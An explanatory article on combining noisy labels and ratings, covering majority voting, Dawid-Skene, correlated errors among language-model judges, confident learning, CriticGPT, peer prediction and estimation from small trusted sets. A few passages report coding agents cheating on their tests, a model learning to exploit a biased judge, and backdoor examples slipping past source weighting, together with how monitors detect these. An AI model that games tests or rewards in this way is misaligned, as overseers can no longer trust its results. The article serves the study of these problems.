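Suppose three people label an email as spam or genuine, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. A majority of five is right 94.2% of the time, and a majority of nine 98.0%. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a larger panel is always more accurate if voters are independent and better than chance. If each person is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, and a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

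A majority vote gives a careful rater and a careless one the same weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the true labels and the quality of each rater together:

1. Take the majority label of each email as a first guess at the truth.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and count how often each rater calls a spam email spam and how often they call a genuine one spam. This gives each rater's error pattern.
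3. Use the error patterns to recalculate how probable it is that each email is spam.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 multiplies the evidence from the raters. If rater $j$ gives an email the label $x_j$, the probability that its true type is $k$ is

$$P(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_j(k, x_j)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of emails of type $k$ and $\theta_j(k, x_j)$ is how often rater $j$ gives that label to emails of that type. Say that half of all emails are spam, Ann is right 95% of the time, and Ben and Cat are each right 60% of the time. Ann calls an email spam and the other two call it genuine. The odds that it is spam are 0.95/0.05 × (0.4/0.6)², or about 8.4 to 1, so the method overrules the majority.

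It may seem impossible to learn that Ann is the best rater without knowing a single true label, but in this simple case the agreement rates are enough. Define a rater's edge as twice their accuracy minus one, which is 0.9 for Ann and 0.2 for Ben and Cat. Two independent raters with edges $e_1$ and $e_2$ agree on a share $(1 + e_1 e_2)/2$ of the emails. Ann agrees with Ben on 59% and with Cat on 59%, while Ben and Cat agree on 52%. The products of their edges are therefore 0.18, 0.18 and 0.04, and

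$$e_{\text{Ann}}^2 = \frac{0.18 \times 0.18}{0.04} = 0.81$$

Ann's edge is 0.9, so she is right 95% of the time. An edge of −0.9 would fit the equation equally well, so the method also has to assume that the raters are mostly right.

Now suppose that Ben and Cat both copy their answers from the same chatbot, which is right 60% of the time. They agree with each other on every email, and each still agrees with Ann on 59%. The same calculation now gives an accuracy of 100% for Ben and Cat and 59% for Ann, because it treats agreement produced by copying as evidence of accuracy. If these estimates are used to settle disagreements, Ann's answer will be rejected whenever she differs from the other two, even though she is the only good rater.

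### When raters make the same mistakes

Raters can share errors without copying each other. Suppose one email in ten is a fake invoice so convincing that it fools everyone, and each rater independently judges eight out of nine of the others correctly. Each rater is still right 80% of the time.

| Number of raters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one email in ten fools everyone |
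|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |

In the last column, accuracy never exceeds 90%, however many raters there are. Unanimity also becomes much weaker evidence that the raters are right. When nine raters all agree, they are wrong about four times in a million if their errors are independent, but 24% of the time with the fake invoices.

Panels of language models behave much more like the last column. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people served as the ground truth. The average correlation between two models' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.39, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula from survey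 statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information as $k$ correlated ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Adding more models of the same kind can't raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, but nobody could have identified it without the true labels. All nine models agreed on 319 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Some of these errors may involve ambiguous sentences that the models read as reasonably as the human majority did. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

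More complex ways of combining the models' votes barely helped. The method of Dawid and Skene scored 70.7% on these sentences, lower than a plain majority vote, and gained less than a percentage point on another data set. Even when Kohli used the true labels to give better models more weight, accuracy rose only to 72.2%.

Using judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. In Kohli's panel, the two models with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a stronger version of this pattern in newer models. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent votes.

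Adding weaker models made the panel's errors less alike. Six leading models had an effective number of votes of 1.9, and adding five small open models raised it to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of votes measures how much information the panel loses and doesn't predict how accurate its majority will be.

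Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. In one test, ten models each judged the same 100 pairs of answers from two sources. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a statistically significant difference between the sources, but counting each pair once did not. For some kinds of question, this happened in up to 28% of such comparisons.

People may do somewhat better. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to four to six independent votes, depending on the data set. The estimate comes from pooled answers, so it can't show whether particular people kept making the same mistakes.

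### Comparing labels with a model's predictions

Hiring several raters for every example is expensive, and many data sets have only one label for each. Confident learning, the method that Northcutt and colleagues used to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets, uses a trained model as the second opinion:

1. Split the examples into parts. Train a model on all the parts but one, have it predict the labels in the part left out, and repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
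2. For each category, find the model's average confidence in that category over the examples that carry its label. This sets a bar. If the model is on average 90% sure of pictures labelled "tiger" and 60% sure of pictures labelled "cheetah", a picture has to reach 90% to count as a tiger and 60% to count as a cheetah.
3. Count how many pictures labelled "tiger" clear the bar for cheetahs, and do the same for every other pair of categories. These counts give an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
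4. If the estimate is 300, flag the 300 examples in which the model's probability for the given label falls furthest below its probability for some other label.

Setting a separate confidence threshold for each category corrects for a model being more confident about some categories than others. Each label is checked against predictions from a model that was not trained on it, because a model that has memorised a wrong label will predict that label.

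The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true category, so a tiger has some fixed chance of being labelled a cheetah, whatever the picture looks like. This is only roughly true, since a tiger in a blurred picture is surely easier to mislabel than one in a clear picture.

Across the ten test sets, human checkers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged labels as wrong, ranging from 15 of 100 for handwritten digits to 275 of 307 for sound recordings. Even a low hit rate saves a lot of work. In a set of 10,000 small photographs, people found 54 errors by checking only 275 images.

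Many of the false alarms were unusual but correctly labelled examples, such as a photograph labelled "airplane" that showed the runway from inside the cockpit, and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine. A developer who deleted every flagged example without a human check would lose the rare examples that a model most needs.

The method can find systematic errors if similar examples with correct labels outnumber them. Some tigers are labeled "cheetah", but most are labeled "tiger", so a model learns what tigers look like and can notice the exceptions. The method fails when most similar examples have wrong labels, as with the sums that the left-to-right worker gets wrong.

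A more powerful model is not necessarily better at finding errors. Northcutt and colleagues found that large image-recognition networks reproduced the systematic errors in their data more than small ones did, matching the original labels of mislabelled examples more often and the corrected labels less often.

### Looking for contradictions in ratings

A developer can check whether chatbot answers in similar cases received similar ratings, even though those ratings don't fall into fixed categories. Suppose one rater preferred a refusal to instructions for picking a neighbour's lock, while another preferred the instructions in an almost identical conversation. At least one of those ratings doesn't fit the standard the developer wants the model to learn, even if nobody has yet decided which.

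In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (July 2026), Song, Watson and colleagues at Google searched for such cases in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons, which Wu also used in the choice-blindness study. For each of the 160,800 training pairs, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar conversations. They asked a language model which of the two answers in the original pair the human rater had preferred, first without help and then with one of the 15 similar pairs and its rating as an example. They then measured how much each example raised or lowered the probability the model gave to the recorded rating.

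The researchers treated two patterns as suspicious. In some pairs, the recorded rating looked normal to the model until it saw how people had rated similar conversations. In others, the rating looked very unlikely from the start, and seeing those examples made it only somewhat more likely. The researchers flagged the 8,500 most extreme pairs, or 5.3% of the collection. They then gave each flagged pair and its most contradictory neighbour to another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked it whether the ratings really conflicted and which was wrong. It confirmed a contradiction in 41% of cases.

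Gemini labeled the flagged pair itself as faulty 32.4% of the time, compared with 14.9% for random pairs. Flagging therefore roughly doubled the chance of finding a fault, but it still missed most faults. If 14.9% of the whole collection is faulty, there are about 24,000 bad ratings, and the audit identified 3,873.

It is hard to say how many of the 3,873 are really wrong, because no person checked them. Song and colleagues ran a similar audit on the collection's test set and had two more models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, review the 450 pairs they had flagged. Gemini found 191 errors there, at least two of the three models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. Even the 38 aren't certain, because models often share mistakes and these three may be biased toward the same kind of answer.

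Cleaning the data improved accuracy only slightly. A model trained on the original ratings predicted 68.5% of the test ratings correctly, and one trained on the repaired ratings predicted 69.0%, with a single training run for each. Deleting every flagged pair without consulting Gemini raised accuracy almost as much, to 68.8%.

Contradictory ratings can come from carelessness, but also from careful raters who disagree about lock-picking. Deleting one of their ratings favours one view without anyone deciding which is right. Shared biases are worse because they produce no contradictions. If every rater prefers flattery, an audit that looks for contradictions won't find the problem.

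### Asking a model to find the mistakes

People often miss errors because they don't know where to look. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point them out. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had done. CriticGPT commented on the altered code, and the contractors ranked its comments, partly by whether it had caught the planted bug. RLHF then trained it to write comments that would rank highly. Planting the bugs provided some ground truth, since the person judging the comments already knew about at least one real error.

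The critic caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, the contractors preferred the critic's comments to a person's 63% of the time.

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critic's comments. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating, which added up to hundreds of errors. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critic, only 6% got a similarly low rating.

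The critic accounts for some of that difference, but the two groups of reviewers saw different answers. Reviewers with the critic's help saw only answers that it had flagged as suspicious, while the others saw "flawless" answers in general. The critic may also have misled some reviewers into marking down a good answer.

That worry is reasonable, because the critic reported more imaginary and trivial problems than human reviewers did. Versions that wrote more comments found more real bugs but also made up more false ones. Contractors who started from the critic's comments and edited or deleted them found about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. This works only if the person can tell a real bug from an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues note that critics might replace human biases with new, consistent ones, and they didn't test whether models trained with a critic's help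 turned out better.

In later results, a critic's success depends on the kind of error it has to find. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a language model looked for signs that coding agents had cheated on their tests. Its score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it could compare ten attempts at once. Its scores stayed between 0 and 0.4 for cheating that could be detected only by understanding what the code meant. In another study they cite, an auditing agent flagged all six training runs in which a model had learned to exploit a biased judge, without being shown the judge. A habit that a model repeats across thousands of answers is probably easier to spot than one subtle bug.

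### Paying people according to what others report

The methods described so far take the ratings as given. Peer prediction tries to improve the ratings by paying people to report honestly, even though nobody can check their reports. It pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's.

Suppose two people read each chatbot answer and report whether it contains a mistake. Half of the answers do, and a careful reader judges correctly 80% of the time. A reader who finds a mistake can expect the other to report one 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 32% for a reader who finds none.

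The original mechanism, which Miller and colleagues published in 2005, treats each reader's report as a forecast of the other's. Reporting a mistake counts as forecasting a 68% chance that the other reader will report one too, and reporting none counts as forecasting a 32% chance. Suppose the mechanism pays 1 minus the squared error of that forecast. If the other reader is honest, a reader who has found a mistake earns 0.78 on average by reporting it and 0.65 by denying it, so neither reader has a reason to lie as long as the other is honest.

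But the readers can earn more without reading the answers. If both always report "no mistake", each earns 0.90, because the forecast of a 32% chance that the other reports a mistake is close to the outcome. Since 2013, many mechanisms have addressed this problem by using several tasks. One simple version pays 1 when two readers' reports on the same answer match and subtracts 1 when a reader's report on one answer matches the other's report on a different answer. Readers who always say "no mistake" then earn nothing, because both pairs of reports match and the two amounts cancel.

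| What both readers do | Average pay, forecast method | Average pay, same answer minus different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Read carefully and report honestly | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Always report "no mistake" | 0.90 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.72 | 0 |
| Read carefully and report the opposite | 0.78 | 0.18 |

The last row shows a gap that no payment rule can close completely. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, proved that for any mechanism of this kind there are situations in which people who all swap the labels in the same way earn at least as much as honest ones. Ann's edge of −0.9 has the same ambiguity. People would need remarkable coordination to exploit this gap, and a handful of checked answers would expose the swap.

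Kong and Schoenebeck proposed a mechanism for a single question with any number of possible answers. Participants report their own answer and predict what others will say. Each person's pay rewards agreement, but the group's total pay rises with disagreement between people who give different answers. People who know about a plan to collude will align their reports to raise their own pay, which lowers everyone's. Honest reporting then pays more than any other strategy that all participants share, except for swapping the answer labels.

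All such mechanisms need some knowledge of how people's observations relate. The forecast method needs the 68% and 32% in advance. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) surveys later mechanisms that need less, but each still relies on an assumption, such as that people's observations are independent once the truth is fixed.

### Cheap agreement

A harder problem is that raters can agree honestly on the wrong thing. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, use the example of students grading one another's essays. In their example, a grader who tries to judge quality gets it right 70% of the time, one who looks only at the writing style judges that correctly 90% of the time, and one who looks only at length is always right about it. Half the essays are good, half are well written and half are long. Under the payment rule that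 subtracts agreement on different tasks, two graders would earn:

| What both graders look at | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement on different essays | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Writing style | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Length | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

In this example length has nothing to do with quality, yet graders who only count pages earn six times as much as those who read for content. The graders don't need to conspire to do this, because everyone can see that length is easy to agree on. The readers in Wu's experiments may well have done something similar when the reward model learned to favor long answers.

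Paying people for agreeing with others also penalizes expertise. When asked which American state is closest to Africa, most people say Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert who knows this earns more by saying Florida.

Kong and Schoenebeck's remedy relies on experts usually knowing what non-experts will say. A grader reports a judgement of the essay's quality and may also report the quick judgements of grammar and length that a lazier grader would make. The mechanism pays for agreement about quality beyond what the quick judgements explain, and pays more for it because it is harder to get. In the essay example, very little of this agreement remains. Among essays with equally good writing, two graders who judge quality agree only about five percentage points more often on the same essay than on different ones. To make up for this, the rate of extra pay would have to be at least ten times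 the rate for length. The designers must also know which judgements take little effort, or have enough essays to work it out.

Prelec and colleagues use the same knowledge to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 70% of people say Florida and expect 95% to agree with them, while 30% say Maine and expect only 20% to agree with them. On average, people predict that 9.5% will say Maine. The real share is 30%, so the method chooses Maine, which is correct, even though most people said Florida. The method needs an informed minority who know that most people disagree with them.

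### Errors that every source shares

If everyone believes the answer is Florida and expects everyone else to say so, nothing in their reports points to Maine. The same problem arises if all of a developer's workers calculate from left to right, so that every label for 2 + 3 × 4 is 20. A majority vote returns 20, and Dawid and Skene's method rates all the workers as excellent. A model trained on the labels predicts 20, similar sums have consistent labels, and peer prediction pays everyone in full. Honest, careful workers would produce the same labels if addition came before multiplication, so a method that uses only the labels can't determine which rule is correct.

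A critic model could object to an arithmetic error because it learned arithmetic from other text. This makes it an outside source, but it can only help find errors that the other text doesn't contain.

Some developers train a model on its own majority vote. The model answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. Gupta and Joshi report that this works surprisingly well at first. In one study, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority and so earned nothing. As the model becomes more consistent, its wrong answers start to match the majority and earn rewards. In a longer run from another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Several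 groups have delayed this collapse without any outside signal, but none of their methods can correct a majority that is consistently wrong.

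## What does a small set of checked examples buy?

If all of a developer's workers calculate from left to right, they will all answer 20 for 2 + 3 × 4 instead of 14. Comparing their labels will not reveal the mistake, but one independently checked sum of that type will. A small collection of independently checked examples, called a trusted set, can also expose shared errors in much harder cases. How much it helps depends on what the developer can assume about the unchecked data and about the trusted set itself.

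### When most of the data are bad

Splitting the data and voting protects against a limited number of corrupted examples, but not against a corrupted majority. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 ratings of a chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100 and wants the average among real users. Real users gave 200 of the ratings, which centre on 65 with a standard deviation of 5. A firm that sells fake reviews wrote the other 800, with 200 centred on each of 20, 35, 50 and 80 and the same standard deviation.

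The data now contain five groups that differ only in their location. If the real users had been the group at 35, the firm could have produced the same 1,000 numbers, so no calculation on the numbers alone can identify the real group.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) therefore studies list-decodable learning, in which a method returns a short list of answers and at least one must be close to the truth. Here the list would be 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. It stays short because a group must be about as large as the honest one to be mistaken for it, and 1,000 ratings have room for only five groups of 200. If the firm had written forty groups of 20 instead, none would be large enough to add an answer to the list.

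Their theorem for averages covers data points with $d$ coordinates each. A share $\alpha$ of the points are honest, with mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in every direction. The rest can be anything, including points chosen by an attacker who has seen the honest ones. Given at least $d/\alpha$ points, a fast algorithm will almost certainly return $m$ candidates $\hat\mu_1, \dots, \hat\mu_m$ such that

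$$m \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min_j \|\hat\mu_j - \mu\| \le O\!\left(\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}\right)$$

The $O$ means "up to a constant factor", which the theorem does not specify. The list has roughly $1/\alpha$ entries, and the best one is within a few standard deviations of the true mean. A more general theorem limits the list to $1/((1-\varepsilon)\alpha)$ entries, rounded down, for a small $\varepsilon$ that the developer chooses. If 20% of the data are honest and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the list has at most five entries, and the square root above is about 3.4. If at least 51% of the data are honest, one answer is enough.

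The algorithm works roughly like this:

1. Give each data point its own estimate of the mean. Choose all the estimates together, so that each lies near its own point but they all fit inside a small ellipse.
2. If some points stretch the ellipse too much, remove them as outliers and start again.
3. Sort the remaining estimates into clusters, repeat the procedure within each cluster, and return one candidate per cluster.

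This limits what an attacker can do. Bad points can shift the answer only a little if they resemble the honest ones, and those that would shift it a lot form a separate cluster.

### Picking the right answer from the list

In what Charikar and colleagues call the semi-verified model, the developer also has a few points known to come from the honest group. If the developer confirms that four ratings came from real users, the average of those ratings will be closer to 65 than to 50 or 80 about 99.7% of the time. A single confirmed rating would identify the right group 87% of the time. In general, the number of verified points needed to choose among $m$ candidates grows only with the logarithm of $m$.

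The four checked ratings alone would give the average to within about 2.5 points, and the group of 200 that they identify gives it to within about 0.4. The theorem guarantees much less accuracy, because a cleverer firm could place fake ratings at the edge of the real group and shift its average. For a single number like this one, a developer might do just as well by checking a few more ratings and discarding the rest.

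The guarantee is more useful when each data point has many coordinates. With 10,000 coordinates, an honest point typically lies $100\sigma$ from the mean, because small deviations in every coordinate add up. Averaging 870 verified points would still leave an error of about $3.4\sigma$. The list of candidates achieves similar accuracy, apart from the unknown constant. A handful of verified points is enough to choose from the list, because the developer compares two candidates only along the line between them, where the honest points vary by only $\sigma$. The method needs at least 50,000 unchecked points.

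The guarantee has other limits. The error doesn't shrink to zero as the developer collects more data. For learning a yes-or-no rule, such as a simple spam filter, even a rule that ignores its input could satisfy Charikar and colleagues' bound. The verified points must also come from the same population as the honest ones. If the four confirmed ratings came from the developer's own staff, who like the chatbot better than its users do, those ratings might point to 80.

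### Many reviewers who each rate a few items

In the example, 20% of the data had to be honest to keep the list down to five. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, found a setting in which a far smaller share is enough. There are $n$ yes-or-no questions, and each reviewer answers $r$ of them, chosen at random. A share $\alpha$ of the reviewers are good, and each of their answers is wrong with probability $p$. The others may answer however they like. The developer knows the true answers to a few random questions. Nearly all the other answers can then be recovered if

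$$\alpha > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}$$

If everyone answers ten questions and good reviewers never make mistakes, it is enough for more than one in 1,024 reviewers to be good. If good reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, more than one in 357 must be good.

The case of two questions per reviewer shows why this works. There are four possible pairs of answers, and if more than a quarter of the reviewers are good, the true pair gets more than a quarter of the responses whatever the others do. At least one other pair then gets less than a quarter, so the developer can rule it out. If only "yes, yes" and "no, no" remain for every two questions, then all the answers are the same, and one verified answer settles them all. With ten questions per reviewer, the same argument applies to 1,024 patterns, so the threshold falls to 1 in 1,024. At or below the threshold, bad reviewers can make all the patterns equally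 common, and the responses then contain no information.

Meister and Valiant suggest using this to pick out the opinions of one group, such as students, from an old market survey that didn't record who was a student. The developer would hire some students to rate a few products and use the survey to estimate students' opinions of the rest.

The result is striking but impractical. It needs around $n^r$ reviewers, so 100 questions with ten answers each would take about $10^{20}$ reviewers. The number of verified answers doesn't depend on $n$, but for the fast algorithm it grows with $2^{2r}$, which is about a million when $r$ is ten. A slower method would need only a few hundred, apart from an unknown constant.

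### Sources with different error rates

Real data sets are rarely split into a few perfect examples and a mass of suspicious ones. A developer may have some checked labels, more from a careful contractor and a great many from an open website. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, gave each data point its own probability of being corrupted, which the developer knows at least roughly. They worked out how well any method can estimate an average from such data. For values that lie within a distance $r$ of some centre, the best possible squared error is, up to a constant factor,

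$$r^2 \min_t \left(\frac{1}{N(t)} + t^2\right)$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of points with a corruption rate of at most $t$. The first term is the chance error, which shrinks as the developer includes more data. The second is the harm that corrupted points can do. Take 100 checked examples, 10,000 from a source that is 5% corrupted and a million from one that is 30% corrupted:

| Data used | Chance error | Harm from corruption | Sum |
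|---|---|---|---|
| Checked examples only | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Also the 5% source | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 |
| Also the 30% source | 0.000001 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |

The developer should use the first two and throw away the million. With roughly 400 checked examples instead of 100, the 5% source would no longer be worth using either.

This is the worst case, in which the corrupted points all bias the estimate in the most damaging direction. The calculation also changes when the developer estimates many quantities at once. For bell-shaped data with $d$ coordinates, the first term becomes $d/N(t)$, so a small checked set gives a poor estimate by itself and dirtier data become more useful. Chaudhuri and colleagues determined the best error in that case only to within a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. They think a method that gives dirtier points less weight, instead of discarding them, might close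 the gap.

### Weighting sources by a reference set

A developer often doesn't know how corrupted each source is. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, estimate this by comparing each source with a small reference set that the developer trusts. Their measure, the discrepancy, is the largest gap that any allowed predictor $h$ can show between its error on the source and its error on the reference set:

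$$d_i = \max_h \left|\,\text{error}_i(h) - \text{error}_{\text{ref}}(h)\,\right|$$

If some predictor does well on the reference set and badly on the source, the two differ in a way that a learner could pick up. For yes-or-no labels, a developer can search for such a predictor by reversing all the labels in one of the two sets and training on both together.

The method then gives each source a weight $\alpha_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, so as to minimise

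$$\sum_i \alpha_i d_i + \lambda \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i}}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of examples from source $i$. The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set, and the second favours spreading the weight over many examples. The developer sets $\lambda$ by testing different values on the reference set.

Suppose the reference set and two sources each have 100 examples, the sources have discrepancies of 0.05 and 0.4, and $\lambda$ is 1. The best weights are 69% for the reference set, 31% for the first source and nothing for the second. A very large $\lambda$ would give each of the three a third of the weight, and a very small one would put all the weight on the reference set.

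Konstantinov and Lampert first tried this on Amazon reviews of 957 products, where the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. For each product they had 100 trusted reviews, plus 100 reviews of every other product. Their method was wrong on 28.9% of new reviews, slightly better than training on the trusted reviews alone (30.1%) or on everything (31.2%).

Their second experiment used animal photographs and 85 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the animal is black. One group of 500 images served as the reference set, and 59 other groups served as the sources. They damaged some of the sources in one of six ways, such as shuffling the labels, blurring the images or labeling everything "yes". This gave 510 combinations of question and type of damage.

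| Damaged sources, out of 59 | Clearly better than the reference set alone | Clearly better than using all the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 505 of 510 | 115 of 510 |
| 30 | 487 | 370 |
| 50 | 442 | 468 |
| 59 | 0 | 484 |

The other cases showed no clear difference, and the method was never clearly worse than either alternative. With 50 of the 59 sources damaged, it still extracted useful information from the remaining nine. When all were damaged, it fell back on the reference set, which is the best any method could do.

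These sources were damaged thoroughly and crudely, though. Corrupting 1% of a source can change any predictor's error on it by at most one percentage point, so the discrepancy barely changes. A source with a few planted backdoor examples would keep nearly all its weight. The method also can't distinguish a wrong source from an honest one that differs from the reference set. When Konstantinov and Lampert classified reviews of a book, reviews of USB drives were honest but of little use, so giving them less weight was right. But an honest source that covers rare cases missing from the reference set would also lose weight, and a developer might need those cases most.

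### Correcting an average

Sometimes a developer needs to know only one number, such as the share of a model's answers that are right. A language model judge can mark every answer cheaply, but with errors. *Prediction-powered inference* is a way to use the judge's verdicts on all the answers and correct them with a few checked ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average in two steps:

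$$\text{estimate} = \text{average of the } N \text{ machine labels} + \text{average of (true} - \text{machine) on the } n \text{ checked examples}$$

Suppose the judge marks 10,000 answers and accepts 30% of them. The developer picks 200 other answers at random from the same model, checks them by hand and also gives them to the judge.

- The judge is wrong on 20 of the 200, or 10%. It rejects 13 right answers and accepts 7 wrong ones.
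- It therefore accepts six too few, so the correction is 6/200, or +3 points. The estimate is 33%.
- The corrections have a variance of 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.0991, and the machine labels have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.
- The standard error, the typical size of the estimate's chance error, is $\sqrt{0.0991/200 + 0.21/10{,}000}$, or 2.3 points.

The 200 checked answers alone would give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.33 \times 0.67/200}$, or 3.3 points. To reach 2.3 without the judge, the developer would have to check about 430 answers. The judge helps because its errors vary less than the answers do. If the judge were always right, the corrections would all be zero and only the tiny second term would remain.

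A developer who trusted the judge's labels would report 30% with a standard error of about 0.5 points. The estimate would look precise but be wrong by more than six standard errors. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who treat machine labels as true also plan studies that are too small.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on six scientific data sets. They hid most of the known labels and replaced them with a model's predictions. In every case, an interval calculated as if the predictions were true missed the real value. The table shows how many checked labels four of the studies needed to reach their conclusion.

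| Conclusion | With predictions | Checked labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Certain chemical changes to proteins are linked to regions without a fixed structure | 316 | 799 |
| More than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms | 189 | 449 |
| The Amazon has lost forest | 21 | 35 |
| The median activity of a yeast gene is above a set level | 764 | 900 |

The savings ranged from 15% to 60%. The guarantee assumes nothing about how the predictions were made, so it holds for systematic errors as well as random ones. It does assume that the checked and unchecked examples come from the same population, and that the model making the predictions did not learn from the checked ones. A model trained on the checked examples would look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) covers the case where a developer has only one small set of labels for both training and correcting,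 and finds that its method works better than setting aside a fixed part of the set for training.

Knowing that 33% of the answers are right doesn't show which of the judge's verdicts are wrong, so the method doesn't clean a data set. For some models, it can correct the training loss. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) calculates the loss on the machine labels, then adds the loss with true labels minus the loss with machine labels, both measured on the checked examples. On average, the result equals the loss on true labels. The paper's guarantees cover models such as linear and logistic regression, which have far simpler loss functions than a neural network.

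### Poor predictions and few checks

A bad judge can make the estimate worse than it would be without a judge. *PPI++* therefore multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight between 0, which removes it, and 1, which gives the original method. The table continues the example with judges of different quality, always with a correction of +3 points.

| Judge wrong on | Standard error, original method | With the best weight | 200 checked answers alone |
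|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 points | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic describe the weighted version as always improving on the checked labels alone, but their claim is about large samples. The developer has to estimate the best weight from the checked labels, and with few of them the estimate may be poor. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for bell-shaped data, the weighted version helps only if the correlation between machine labels and true ones is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of checked labels. That threshold is 0.07 for 200 labels, 0.24 for 20 and 0.5 for six. The judge in the example has a correlation of 0.77, so it would help even with very few checks, but a developer with six labels can hardly know that the correlation is so high.

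Mani and colleagues also found that using the same checked labels to set the weight and calculate the standard error makes the result look more certain than it is. They recommend splitting the labels in half, setting the weight on one half and estimating on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software package that reports judge-based statistics only when there are at least 15 checked labels. Above that minimum, the false alarm rate stayed near its intended level in about 3.7 million simulated trials with biased and noisy judges.

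### When the checked set misleads

All these methods treat the trusted set as correct. Suppose the person checking the 200 answers shares half of the judge's mistakes, perhaps because both used the same faulty answer key. The judge now seems to be wrong only 5% of the time, the correction shrinks to about 1.5 points, and the estimate falls to 31.5%. The standard error also falls, from 2.3 points to 1.6, so the estimate looks more precise even though it is less accurate.

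The trusted set must also resemble the cases that matter. If the developer checked only ordinary sums, the program with the "kindly" backdoor would look perfect, however many sums they checked. When the trusted set is used to correct an average, a random sample of the data is enough, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) state that assumption explicitly in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

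If the sample isn't random, the choice of correction matters. Suppose the 200 answers came from an easier set of questions, on which 60% of answers are right, and the judge errs on right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. It rejects 19.7% of right answers and accepts 5.2% of wrong ones. With more right answers to reject, the average correction grows to 9.7 points, and prediction-powered inference gives 39.7% instead of 33%. An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the two error rates instead:

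$$\frac{\text{share accepted} - \text{FP}}{1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}} = \frac{0.300 - 0.052}{0.751} = 33\%$$

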